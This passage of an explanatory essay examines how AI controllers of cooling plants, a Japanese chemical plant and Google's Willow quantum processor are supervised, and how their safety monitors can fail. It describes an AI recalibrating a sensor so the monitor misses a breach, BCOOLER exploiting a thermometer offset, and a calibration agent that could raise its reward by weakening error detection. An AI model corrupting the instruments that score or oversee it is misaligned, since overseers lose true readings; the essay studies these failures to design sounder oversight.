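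Using AI output in a safety layer normally breaks the separation that Simplex depends on. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if that output comes from a function independent of the one being supervised, meaning that neither uses the other's output, even indirectly. Lane detection and obstacle detection met this condition in the driving model they used. If both fail, however, the car may be more likely to crash than with a fully separate safety layer. The proof covers only stationary obstacles and assumes that no sensor fails.

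### A room that must stay below 27 °C

That last assumption matters most for a controller that calibrates its own instruments. For example, a room full of equipment must stay below 27 °C, and it warms by 0.5 °C a minute without cooling. The monitor checks the temperature every 5 minutes, and the fallback cooling needs 3 minutes to take effect.

In the worst case, the temperature passes the switching threshold just after a check. The monitor notices 5 minutes later, and the room goes on warming for another 3. The threshold must therefore be

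27 − 0.5 × (5 + 3) = 23 °C.

Suppose the AI has recalibrated the sensor to read 1.5 °C low. The monitor receives a reading of 23 °C when the room is at 24.5 °C. The room can then warm by another 4 °C, to 28.5 °C, before the fallback stops the rise, even though the monitor and the fallback have both worked as designed.

Checking more often does not help, because the room always exceeds its limit by the sensor error. With a check every minute, the threshold could rise to 25 °C, giving the AI a wider temperature range to work in. But the false reading would delay the switch until the room reached 26.5 °C, and the temperature would again rise to 28.5 °C.

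A wrong warming rate has a similar effect. If new equipment raises the rate to 0.7 °C a minute, the room reaches 28.6 °C even when the switch happens at a correctly measured 23 °C. The time between checks can also change, for example when a busy computer runs the monitor less often. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a way to handle this by designing a separate backup controller for each sampling period.

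The monitor therefore needs its own temperature sensor, with calibration the AI cannot change. It also needs an up-to-date figure for how fast the room warms, and regular tests of how long the fallback takes to work. The AI must have no write access to any of these, or to the monitor's threshold and clock. Sha lists this kind of protection, which keeps faults in the complex software from corrupting the simple part, among the properties that engineers must verify.

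The monitor and the AI controller can sometimes share sensors. On Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the monitor and the network used readings from the same two angle sensors. The trusted side read the sensors and passed the values on, so the network could not alter the monitor's readings. This protects against a faulty AI, but a broken sensor would give both wrong readings. The room could have two thermometers on separate circuits, with an alarm and a switch to the fallback whenever they differ by more than 0.5 °C. If at least one of them is accurate, the monitor's reading can then be wrong by at most 0.5 °C without setting off the alarm, and a threshold of 22.5 °C allows for that error.

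Bansal and colleagues' proof shows why the recalibrated sensor defeats the monitor. The monitor supervises the AI's temperature control, which depends on the sensor's calibration. If the monitor uses the same calibration, one fault can affect both, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Layers of protection in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries use several layers of protection. The ordinary control system holds the process near its setpoints. If a value drifts too far, an alarm alerts an operator. If it drifts further, a safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves shuts the process down. After that, a relief valve may release excess pressure, and a containment wall may limit the damage from a spill.

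Sha and colleagues divided a plant's states along similar lines in 1995. Operational states are those the plant needs to do its work, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie in between. A safety device is triggered when the plant leaves its operational states. For example, a circuit breaker trips when the current is too large. A Simplex fallback usually acts earlier and keeps the machine running, as does the failover that Google built for its cooling plants. A safety system stops the process, and should do so whichever controller is in charge.

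Engineers call each occasion on which the safety system has to act a demand. They estimate the accident rate by multiplying the number of demands a year by the probability that the system fails on demand. Take a system that fails on 1 demand in 100:

- At 0.1 demands a year, it allows 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years.
- At one demand a year, it allows 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one in 100 years.

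The failure probability depends largely on how often hidden faults develop and how often engineers test for them. Suppose a shutdown valve develops a hidden fault once in 150 months on average, and engineers test it every three months. A fault goes unnoticed for about a month and a half on average, so the valve is out of action about 1 per cent of the time.

Adding a second layer that also fails on 1 demand in 100 would reduce combined failures to 1 demand in 10,000, but only if the layers fail independently. If both read the same temperature transmitter, and it is wrong on 1 demand in 500, they will fail together at least that often, which is 20 times the rate for independent layers.

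A controller that retunes itself can change the demand rate without anybody touching the safety system. If the AI saves energy by running closer to a limit, disturbances that used to pass unnoticed will trigger a shutdown. In the example, a tenfold rise in demands makes accidents ten times as frequent, and the plant would need a safety system that fails on only 1 demand in 1,000 to restore the original accident rate. An AI that holds the process steadier could instead reduce the demand rate, but in both cases the old estimate came from a plant under a different controller.

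Counting shutdowns is a slow way to find out whether demands on the safety system have become more frequent. If demands arrive at random and their average rate has risen from 0.1 to one a year, there is still a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the first year. That chance falls to 5 per cent over about three years, but a controller that adjusts itself every week will have changed many times by then. Two demands in one year would be a clearer signal, because at the old rate that would happen in only about one year in 200. Operators can learn sooner by tracking milder signs, such as alarms, switches to the fallback and the hours the process spends close to a limit.

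## AI control of cooling plants and a chemical plant

Google's data-centre cooling has this kind of fallback. In 2016, the AI only recommended settings, and operators carried them out. By 2018, it was controlling the cooling directly, partly because the operators had asked for that.

### Google's cooling, from advice to control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained a group of neural networks on readings that thousands of sensors had already logged. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended actions would keep the plant within its limits.

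Evans and Gao reported a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, equivalent to 15 per cent of all the energy the building used apart from its computers. Their published evidence was a graph of one typical test day, with the AI's recommendations switched on and later off. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim in 2018 because it had not been peer reviewed and others could not reproduce it.

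The operators learned from the AI's advice that, for example, spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy. But they had to vet and carry out each recommendation themselves, and they told Google that this took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, say that the operators wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

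Under direct control, the system repeats four steps every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software selects the actions that should use the least energy while satisfying the safety constraints.
4. The data centre's own control system checks those actions against its own constraints and carries them out.

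This cycle produces 288 decisions a day, too many for a person to approve one at a time. Operators instead set limits on what the AI may do, and they can switch it off. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but explain only some of them, so parts of the right-hand column below are inferences from how each mechanism would work.

| Mechanism | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which removes actions the AI has little confidence in | A risky proposal in conditions the networks have rarely met, such as a record heatwave |
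| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and again on site | An unsafe command that one set of checks misses |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | A broken connection that would leave the plant following old instructions |
| Continuous monitoring of the safety constraints | A plant that drifts past a limit although every command looked acceptable |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A breach that nobody notices in time |
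| Smooth transfer during a failover | A sudden change in pump speed or valve position caused by the switch itself |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | A long spell without the AI, when the plant still has to run |
| Human override, which supersedes any AI action | A problem that an operator sees but the written constraints do not cover |

A false sensor reading could get past most of these, as in the example of the 27 °C room, and Gamble and Gao do not mention separate instruments for the safety checks.

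Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, giving up some possible savings for safety and reliability. Neural networks usually predict best in conditions similar to their training data, and there is more time to correct a bad decision when the plant is running well inside its limits. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Google reported that AI control reduced the energy needed per ton of cooling by 12 per cent at launch and by around 30 per cent nine months later, compared with the historical record from before AI control. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. However, a comparison with the past cannot separate the effect of learning from changes in weather or equipment. The graph covers a winter, and one operator praised the AI for using winter conditions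 to make colder water than normal, so the season may explain part of the rise.

The type of AI is also unclear. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source showing that it was not predictive control, in which software forecasts the effects of possible actions and picks the best. The 2018 description fits either method. Google has also used predictive control, since *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* credits it with a 17.9 per cent cost reduction at the company's data centres. The forecasts matter more to an overseer than the label because, if the software logs them, an engineer can compare the predicted temperature with the actual one.

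### The trials with Trane

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later project's controller in much more detail. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. They call their algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres, which suggests but doesn't prove that the data-centre controller also used reinforcement learning.

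The controller, BCOOLER, was tested at a chiller plant serving several university buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER proposed twelve settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. The building-management system ran its own safety checks, changed the settings if necessary, and passed them to the equipment.

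BCOOLER chose the settings as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations that obeyed every limit on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks, each trained from a different random start, predicted the energy use and 24 sensor readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
3. For each reading with an upper limit u, it kept only the combinations that satisfied μ + ασ ≤ u. Here μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread of their predictions, and α sets the degree of caution. The team used α = 1.
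4. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding the spread as a penalty. In 5 per cent of cases it explored, choosing partly at random and subtracting the spread instead.

Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 45 °F (about 7 °C). If the networks predict an average of 44 °F with a spread of 0.5 °F, the sum is 44.5 °F and BCOOLER keeps the option. If the average is the same but the spread is 1.5 °F, the sum is 45.5 °F and BCOOLER discards the option.

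BCOOLER also uses the spread in its final choice, normally by adding it to the predicted power and preferring the lowest score. An option predicted to draw 500 kW with a spread of 10 scores 510, and beats one predicted to draw 490 kW with a spread of 30, which scores 520. When BCOOLER explores, it subtracts the spread instead. The scores become 490 and 460, and it favours the second option because that option might use much less power. About 14 of its 288 daily decisions are experiments of this kind. The log should mark them so that an operator who sees an odd setting can tell whether it was an experiment.

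The team also retrained the controller's networks daily on all the data collected so far, so their parameters could change from day to day.

Weather and occupancy affect a building's energy use, so to make the comparison fair, the team alternated BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller daily for about three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each changeover, grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, and compared only hours in the same group. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as Trane's controller, which engineers had tuned before the trials.

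This is stronger evidence than a comparison with past years, although it still comes from the companies involved. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was running near capacity and the AI had few choices. Savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the model had improved with more data, because they had fixed software faults, or because autumn weather left more room for savings. The same uncertainty applies to the rise in Google's figures.

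### Trouble with limits and tests

The facility managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. With the researchers and Trane, they arrived at 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings. Some constraints conflicted, so at times no combination of settings was allowed and BCOOLER could not propose any. Others were too strict, which the team discovered when Trane's controller took sensible actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take, and when both controllers broke the same limit.

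BCOOLER was guaranteed to stay within the limits on settings because it discarded any setting outside them, but it could break the limits on readings if its predictions were wrong. Its networks also predicted only 15 minutes ahead, and some effects lasted longer than that. For example, chillers were not to switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the team wrote separate rules for the number of chillers.

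Testing the networks took more than measuring their accuracy, because early versions predicted the old data well but made no use of the proposed settings. Trane's controller had hardly varied some settings, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and load alone. Such a network is useless for choosing between settings, because it predicts the same result for all of them.

The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use moved as engineers expected. For example, going from two chillers to one at low load should reduce it. They built a few dozen such relationships into a test that became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. They also stopped training on data from Trane's controller. They had about ten times as much of it, but BCOOLER's own data contained more varied settings. They could not measure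 how much each remedy helped, because that would have meant running different versions side by side for longer than the trials lasted.

Sensor drift caused a subtler problem. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the thermometer in the main supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main thermometer read exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the main thermometer is right. If the chiller's thermometer is right instead, the water is really at 47 °F and the faulty main thermometer has let the AI exceed the limit, but the energy savings look the same in both cases.

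Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerance or failed to produce any settings. Either company could also turn BCOOLER off. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

### Cooling systems in 2025 and 2026

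Companies now sell this kind of control widely, but good public evidence remains scarce. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites one production data centre where reinforcement learning from logged data saved 14 to 21 per cent of energy. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the double-digit savings being quoted are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to an operator's own site.

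Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google's system controls cooling directly. Google announced in 2018 that it did, but Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system as making recommendations that people review and carry out.

The newest systems act faster. Phaidra (2026), which sells AI control for data centres, says its reinforcement-learning agent sets the temperature targets of liquid-cooling units in live facilities. According to the company, the agent reads the power draw of the computer racks and responds in under ten seconds, whereas an ordinary controller responds only once the coolant warms, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra also reports that this cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned PID control, and that the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the agents across its liquid-cooled fleet.

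Phaidra also says that operators can safely raise the water temperature once the agent has steadied the system. This saves energy but leaves the fallback PID controller less room for overshoot. Suppose processors must slow down when their coolant exceeds 50 °C, and a sudden load pushes the coolant 8 °C above its target under PID control. The target can be no higher than 42 °C. If the agent cuts the overshoot to 2 °C, the operator can raise the target to 48 °C. But if the agent fails just before a load jump, the PID controller will let the coolant reach 56 °C. The fallback therefore needs its own lower target and enough time to reach it.

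*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooling controllers, describes a more gradual route to live use. After simulation, engineers would try the controller on a small physical test rig. It would then run in "shadow mode" at a real data centre, logging its decisions without carrying them out, and engineers would compare them with the existing system's decisions. After that, it would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode is safe, but the plant is still responding to the old controller, so engineers cannot see what effect the AI's decisions would have had. The early BCOOLER networks, which predicted well under Trane's rules, could have looked convincing at that stage.

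AI controllers in ordinary buildings are also becoming more independent. BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste* reports that Trane bought BrainBox AI, a maker of building-control software, in early 2025 and that their network covers more than 68,000 buildings. BrainBox's founder envisages agents that adjust temperatures without human intervention. Besides its research on reinforcement learning, Trane has announced a predictive controller that uses neural networks for its forecasts. Honeywell has a platform whose agents can coordinate building systems autonomously, and a pilot is under way at an NVIDIA campus, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026).

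### An AI that moves the valves at a chemical plant

The cooling controllers mostly set targets for ordinary control loops to follow. By contrast, an AI from the automation company Yokogawa directly moves two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR when the trial began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Almost all the public information about this system comes from Yokogawa and its customer.

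The valves serve a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level or product quality drops, and operators aim to use as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Neither PID control nor the plant's more advanced automation had worked well enough, so operators adjusted both valves by hand.

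The companies trained the AI in a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data (Yokogawa, 2022). They then checked its behaviour against past records, including how it would have acted when problems occurred, and against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later Yokogawa case study, reports that operators entered the AI's proposed valve positions by hand before it took control. This tests more than shadow mode does, because the column responds to the AI's choices while a person can still refuse them.

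The AI then ran the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa says that all the product met the required standard and that "only monitoring was needed".

The AI took over one job within the plant's existing control system and sent its commands through it. That system had interlocks and worked alongside separate emergency shutdown and fire-protection equipment. The companies kept all these protections and planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa does not report how often any interlock or alarm acted during the trial, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI triggered them more or less often than the operators had.

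According to the case study, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had a way to stop it, but evidently some did not feel free to use it without asking. Yokogawa says that operators are now comfortable with the system and learn from its unusual moves.

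ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after running it for about another year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control and that operation stayed stable as the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. In the case study, staff say the AI keeps the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level and that they hope to reach 2 per cent.

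Yokogawa's statements do not agree on whether the AI changed. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The case study says a new version, which Yokogawa had revised using data from the trial, started in April 2022 after such a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or Yokogawa may have used "the same model" loosely. An investigator would need to know which version was running on a given day, and the public record doesn't show this.

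There is little independent evidence for Yokogawa's results. Process Worldwide's *Next-Gen Control Technology AI Autonomously Runs Chemical Plant for 35 Days* cites a press release as its source. The professor who praises the results in Yokogawa's announcements works at the institute that developed the algorithm with the company. The strongest outside evidence is that the customer kept using the system, which suggests that it works but does not verify the 40 per cent figure.

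Staff at the plant say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if anything goes wrong. For these valves, normal operation meant skilled people constantly adjusting them. Unlike a Google cooling plant, which can fall back on automatic rules, Yokkaichi needs operators who still know how to run the column, and JSR had given the loss of experienced staff as one reason for trying AI.

### How much freedom Finnish industry allows

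In many industrial settings, AI still needs human approval to make changes. In November 2026, ETN, a Finnish electronics news site, reported on a market survey of the networks that connect industrial equipment, carried out by the IT company Advania. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, knew of no such network in Finland where AI changed its operation without human approval. A bad change can stop production or create a safety hazard, and some sites already require a second expert to check changes that people make.

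Lindfors says customers want an AI to explain its proposals, the reasons for them and their risks, and to present a plan for undoing the change if it fails. He expects companies to start with tasks whose consequences they can contain and to loosen the limits as the AI proves reliable. Advania sells network services and its findings are about managing networks, so they do not show how often AI controls Finnish cooling plants or chemical processes.

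A separate survey by Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, points to similar caution. In *Laajat tulokset* (2026), 29 per cent of the organisations using AI used it in tasks critical to their core business, while 92 per cent used it in less critical ones. The agency calls the results indicative, as only 54 organisations replied. However, 47 per cent of respondents planned to introduce AI in critical tasks. Lindfors's demand for a way to undo mistakes will be harder to meet in such tasks if the AI controls a physical process rather than network settings, because returning a valve to its old position does not recover a spoiled batch.

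## A quantum processor that recalibrates itself from its own errors

In 2025, Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind reported that a reinforcement-learning agent had tuned more than a thousand settings of the Willow quantum processor, guided by errors the processor detected in itself. By comparison, BCOOLER, the cooling controller, chose twelve settings at a time. The Willow agent only picks numbers, unlike the language-model agents that write calibration code, but it picks far too many for a person to review. It also tunes the gates that detect the errors, so it helps calibrate the measurements used to score it.

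### Why the settings go out of date

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Willow's qubits are superconducting circuits. To perform an operation, or gate, the control electronics send a shaped pulse, and the gate is accurate only if the pulse has the right amplitude, frequency and phase. The right values change over time. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Sivak, Morvan and colleagues, 2025) lists causes ranging from material defects near the qubits to temperature changes in the control electronics.

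To calibrate a gate, engineers usually prepare a qubit in a known state, apply pulses and measure the result. Measurement destroys a superposition, so they can't do this to a qubit that is holding part of a computation. In earlier experiments, they stopped the whole computation to recalibrate. Useful algorithms may have to run for days or months, which makes repeated stops impractical.

*Syndrome-based Calibration Using Gate-Error Amplification* (Kamen, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to avoid stopping the computation completely. Engineers can move the information to qubits that are already calibrated, or rearrange the error-correcting code around the qubits that need calibration. Both methods need spare qubits, and rearranging the code can temporarily weaken its protection.

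### Counting errors instead of failures

Quantum error correction spreads the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. In the surface code, the main code Google used, data qubits sit in a grid with measure qubits between them. About once a microsecond, each measure qubit checks whether its neighbours have even or odd parity, without revealing the information they store. If the parity changes from one check to the next, the processor records a detection event. A program called a decoder then works out which errors probably caused the pattern of events. If the decoder is wrong, a logical error corrupts the computation.

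The code's distance, d, measures how much protection it gives. A distance-5 code uses 49 physical qubits and can correct any two errors, so a logical error takes at least three. Larger codes protect better only if the physical error rate stays well below a threshold of around 0.1 to 1 per cent, and drift pushes the rate up towards that threshold.

Ideally the agent would minimise the logical error rate. But logical errors become exponentially rarer as the code grows, so measuring their rate takes ever more cycles, and a single overall rate says little about which of a thousand settings to change. The team therefore gave the agent a surrogate objective, a measurable quantity to optimise in place of the one that matters:

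C = E[D].

Here D is 1 when a detector (a parity comparison) registers an event and 0 otherwise. E[D] is the average of D over all detectors and many cycles.

If the physical error rate is ε, then C is roughly proportional to ε. The logical error rate of a distance-5 code is roughly proportional to ε³, because it takes three errors to cause one logical error. For distance d the power is (d + 1)/2, which gives

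∇ log(logical error rate) ≈ ((d + 1)/2) ∇ log C,

where ∇ stands for the change produced by a small change in the settings. At distance 5, a 1 per cent fall in detection events should therefore mean about 3 per cent fewer logical errors. The team nudged Willow's settings in random directions and found that the relation held approximately for small changes.

### One round of learning

For the distance-5 surface code, the agent controlled 1,582 settings. Each single-qubit gate had five, including the pulse's amplitude and frequency, and each two-qubit gate had seven. Another eight per qubit corrected distortions in a control line, and the rest were phase corrections. For each setting, the agent stored a mean, which was its current best guess, and a spread, which determined how widely it experimented around that guess.

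Each round of learning, or epoch, followed the same steps:

1. The agent drew 40 complete sets of settings at random, using the means and spreads.
2. The processor ran a short memory test with each set. It prepared a logical state, preserved it for 25 cycles and read it out, and repeated this 4,000 times.
3. Software calculated how often each detector registered an event. Fewer events earned a higher reward.
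4. The agent shifted the means towards sets that had scored well and adjusted the spreads.

All the settings change at once, so one good score doesn't show which change helped. The agent narrows down the possibilities with a map of which gates each detector can sense. On average, a setting affects only 18 of the 97 detection rates that make up the reward, and the agent ignores the others when it updates that setting. The effects of unrelated settings also tend to average out over the 40 sets.

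On a stable machine, the spreads would shrink as the agent settled on the best values. The team added a term to the objective that favours wider spreads, so that the agent keeps experimenting and can follow drift.

### Results on the processor

Human experts first spent several days tuning the processor by conventional methods. The agent then cut the logical error rate by about 20 per cent, averaged over five runs each on the surface code and a related design, the colour code. For the surface code at distance 5, the scaling relation implies that a cut of this size requires only about 7 per cent fewer detection events.

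The team reported a record low logical error rate of 0.077 per cent per cycle with a distance-7 surface code. Much of the improvement came from a better decoder, since a simpler one gave 0.142 per cent on data from the same tuned settings. Changing the decoder cut the rate by nearly half, more than the agent's tuning usually did.

To test the agent's response to drift, the researchers shifted several settings while it was running, some suddenly and others in a smooth wave. The agent's steering cut the average logical error rate by 24 per cent compared with leaving the original calibration in place, and made the rate 2.4 times as stable, measured by its standard deviation. Adjusting the decoder as well raised these figures to 31 per cent and 3.5 times.

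The team adjusted the decoder after the experiment, using saved data and measured logical errors, which would not normally be available during a computation. *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors* (Sivak and Klimov, 2026) quotes only the 3.5-fold figure and credits it to reinforcement learning, without mentioning the decoder. The 2.4-fold figure is the relevant one for judging how well the agent controlled the hardware.

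After a sudden shift, the agent made about 63 per cent of the correction within about 130 epochs, the time constant of its exponential response. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 390 epochs. An epoch lasted between one and ten minutes in the laboratory, so 130 epochs would take between about two and 22 hours. The tests need only about 4 seconds of processor time per epoch, so if engineers could remove the other delays, 130 epochs would take about nine minutes.

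The agent also reduced slow fluctuations from natural drift by about 4 decibels, or a factor of 2.5 in power. In another test, the researchers scrambled all the settings until the logical result was no better than chance. The agent took about 1,000 epochs to restore the performance of the expert calibration.

*Nature* published the paper in July 2026, according to PostQuantum's *Reinforcement Learning Quantum Error Correction* (2026). The Willow results have therefore passed peer review, which Google's early cooling figures lacked.

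### Steering during a computation exists only in simulation

On Willow, the agent learned from thousands of short tests, each with a freshly prepared state, so a bad set of settings spoiled only a few tests. A long computation has a single state that must be protected throughout, and every experiment with the settings puts it at risk. The team has so far studied that situation only in simulation.

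| Test | Where | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning after experts, distance 5 | Willow | 1,582 | About 20% fewer logical errors |
| Injected drift, distance 5 | Willow | 924 | 2.4 times as stable |
| Recovery from scrambled settings | Willow | 1,582 | About 1,000 epochs |
| Steering one long computation, distance 3 | Simulation | 41 | Beats fixed settings if drift is slow enough |
| Scaling up to distance 15 | Simulation | 38,670 | Learning speed does not depend on code size |

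The steering simulation covered 1.8 billion cycles, equivalent to half an hour on a processor with a one-microsecond cycle. In its model, each gate's error rate rises with the square of the distance between a setting p and its best value p*:

ε = ε₀ + Ω(p − p*)².

Here ε₀ is the error that no setting can remove, and Ω is the gate's sensitivity. If the agent draws p at random with mean μ and spread σ, the average error rate becomes

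ε₀ + Ω[(μ − p*)² + σ²].

The σ² term is the error that experimenting adds. If the agent's mean lags one unit behind the best value and its spread is also one unit, the extra error is 2Ω. A fixed setting that has drifted by one unit adds only Ω, so the agent does more harm than good. If the fixed setting is five units off, it adds 25Ω, and steering is much better.

Sivak and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied how strongly the objective favoured wide spreads. With too much exploration, the means tracked the drift well, but the settings that the simulated processor ran performed poorly. With too little, the agent fell behind the drift. At the best level, steering beat a fixed calibration if the drift completed no more than one full swing every 150 epochs, or about four and a half minutes in the simulation. The agent cannot correct faster disturbances, such as those from high-energy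 particles striking the chip.

The hardware figures don't include this loss. The team evaluated the agent on Willow using its mean settings, not its random draws, so a real computation steered with those draws would gain less.

The distance-15 simulation, which had close to 40,000 settings, started from a badly calibrated processor and tested whether learning slows down as the code grows. Learning didn't slow down, because each detector still depends on only a limited number of nearby settings. The simulation left out crosstalk, in which a pulse meant for one qubit disturbs others. The team acknowledges that strong crosstalk could make learning speed depend on the size of the processor.

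Other researchers have since looked for more efficient ways to explore. In *Provably Efficient Self-Calibrating Quantum Fault Tolerance*, Gong and Hu (2026) replaced the learning agent with a simpler rule that nudges settings one way, then the opposite way, and compares the detection rates. In their simulations, the rule did as well as or better than their own version of Google's agent. The agent's detection rate rose slightly after reaching its lowest point because the agent kept exploring, whereas the simpler rule settled.

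Kamen and colleagues limit the experiments to short intervals and to selected gates that are far apart. During an interval, the processor performs a chosen two-qubit gate three times instead of once. Two of the three gates cancel out, so the computation is unaffected, but any error in the control settings builds up and becomes easier to detect. In simulation, this cut the measurements needed by a factor of about eight. It also reduced the excess logical failures by 31 to 40 per cent and could follow drift about 1.9 times as fast, compared with the same method without repetition. Between intervals the processor runs normally, so a log could record which gates were under test and when.

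### Reading a thousand settings

An engineer can read everything the Willow agent has learned about the settings, because the agent stores only a mean and a spread for each one, and each setting has a physical meaning, such as the amplitude of a particular pulse. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (Bukov and Marquardt, 2026) lists interpretability among the open challenges for reinforcement learning in this field, but the Willow agent is much easier to read than a neural network. Sivak and colleagues chose the simple format because they had too little data to train anything more complex, not because it is readable, and they suggest neural networks as a future improvement.

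People can read each number, but the whole set is hard to judge. A complete log of the distance-5 experiment would contain 40 × 1,582 = 63,280 trial values per epoch, or about 1.4 billion a day at 4 seconds per epoch. People would need software to pick out the few that deserve attention.

The way the team prepares its data is one way to do this. Before learning starts, the team rescales the settings so that a one-unit change to any type of setting raises the detection rate by a similar amount. An operator's display could use the same units and flag, say, any setting whose mean has moved more than five units since the last calibration. The detector map could then show which detectors that setting affects.

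Some alarms would still be false. Gong and Hu point out that certain combinations of settings can change without affecting the detection rate. For example, a phase correction after one gate and another before the next gate on the same qubit add together, so if one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the circuit can behave exactly as before. Both settings might change a lot without doing harm. Conversely, many small changes could each look acceptable but together make the processor perform worse. To judge the settings, an operator has to know how the processor performs with all of them together.

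### Fewer detected errors, or worse detection

The detection rate is the obvious measure of performance, but the two-qubit gates that the agent tunes also carry out the parity checks, and some of the control-line corrections affect how the processor reads out and resets its qubits. As with the thermometer whose offset the AI could change, the score might improve only because the instrument has become less accurate.

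Suppose, as an extreme case, that the gates linking a measure qubit to its neighbours stopped working. The measure qubit would return the same result every cycle, whatever happened to the data qubits. Its detectors would stop registering errors, and the agent would receive a higher reward while errors accumulated undetected.

Gong and Hu give a reason to think this is unlikely near a good calibration. They prove that, for a broad class of control errors, the detection rate there is bowl-shaped, so moving a setting away from its best value raises the rate, provided the detectors can sense the change at all. An agent that starts near the bottom and takes small steps will therefore tend to return to the good calibration. The proof assumes that the processor mixes in random operations that make control errors behave like random flips, and it does not cover correlated drift. Far from a good calibration,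 there may be several bowls, and a low detection rate no longer guarantees that the settings are right.

The Willow team used memory tests as well as the detection rate to judge the agent's settings. After every five epochs of learning, it ran 200,000 tests with the agent's mean settings and another 200,000 with the original ones. The researchers knew which logical state they had prepared, so they could decode the results and count how often the final state was wrong. The 20 per cent improvement comes from these counts.

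The agent had learned the distance-7 settings from 25-cycle tests on one type of logical state. The team then tried the settings on two types of state, on runs of 10 to 150 cycles, and on smaller codes within the same grid. Logical errors fell in every case, which would be hard to explain if the agent had merely stopped its detectors from registering errors.

Google has published the data and a mathematical description of the algorithm, so outsiders can repeat part of this check by analysing the logical errors themselves. But the code is proprietary, so Gong and Hu had to write their own version of the agent.

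### What could replace the logical check

A memory test works because the researchers know the right answer in advance. During a real computation, the logical state is generally unknown, and measuring that state would destroy it. The agent could keep learning from detection events, but nobody could directly confirm that logical errors were falling too. Some possible substitutes for this check are published proposals, and others are inferences from how the system works.

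Google's procedure suggests running memory tests before and after each computation. Engineers could also keep a second logical qubit in a known state on the same chip and measure it from time to time, though this idea is an inference. Because the second qubit uses different gates, measuring it might reveal a temperature change in shared electronics but not a badly tuned pulse elsewhere.

Tests also become slower as processors improve. At Willow's record rate, 100 logical errors occur in about 130,000 cycles, or 0.13 seconds. At one error in a billion cycles, they would take about 28 hours. Engineers could test smaller codes on patches of the grid, which fail more often and so give quicker results, but extrapolating from them would again rely on the scaling relation.

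**A running estimate.** *ReloQate* (2026) proposes a monitor that predicts each logical qubit's error rate during operation. If the rate gets too high, the system moves the qubit to a spare area of the chip while it deals with the drift. The evidence comes from simulations. If such a monitor uses the same detection events as the agent, a fault that suppresses those events will mislead both, as the recalibrated sensor did in the 27 °C room.

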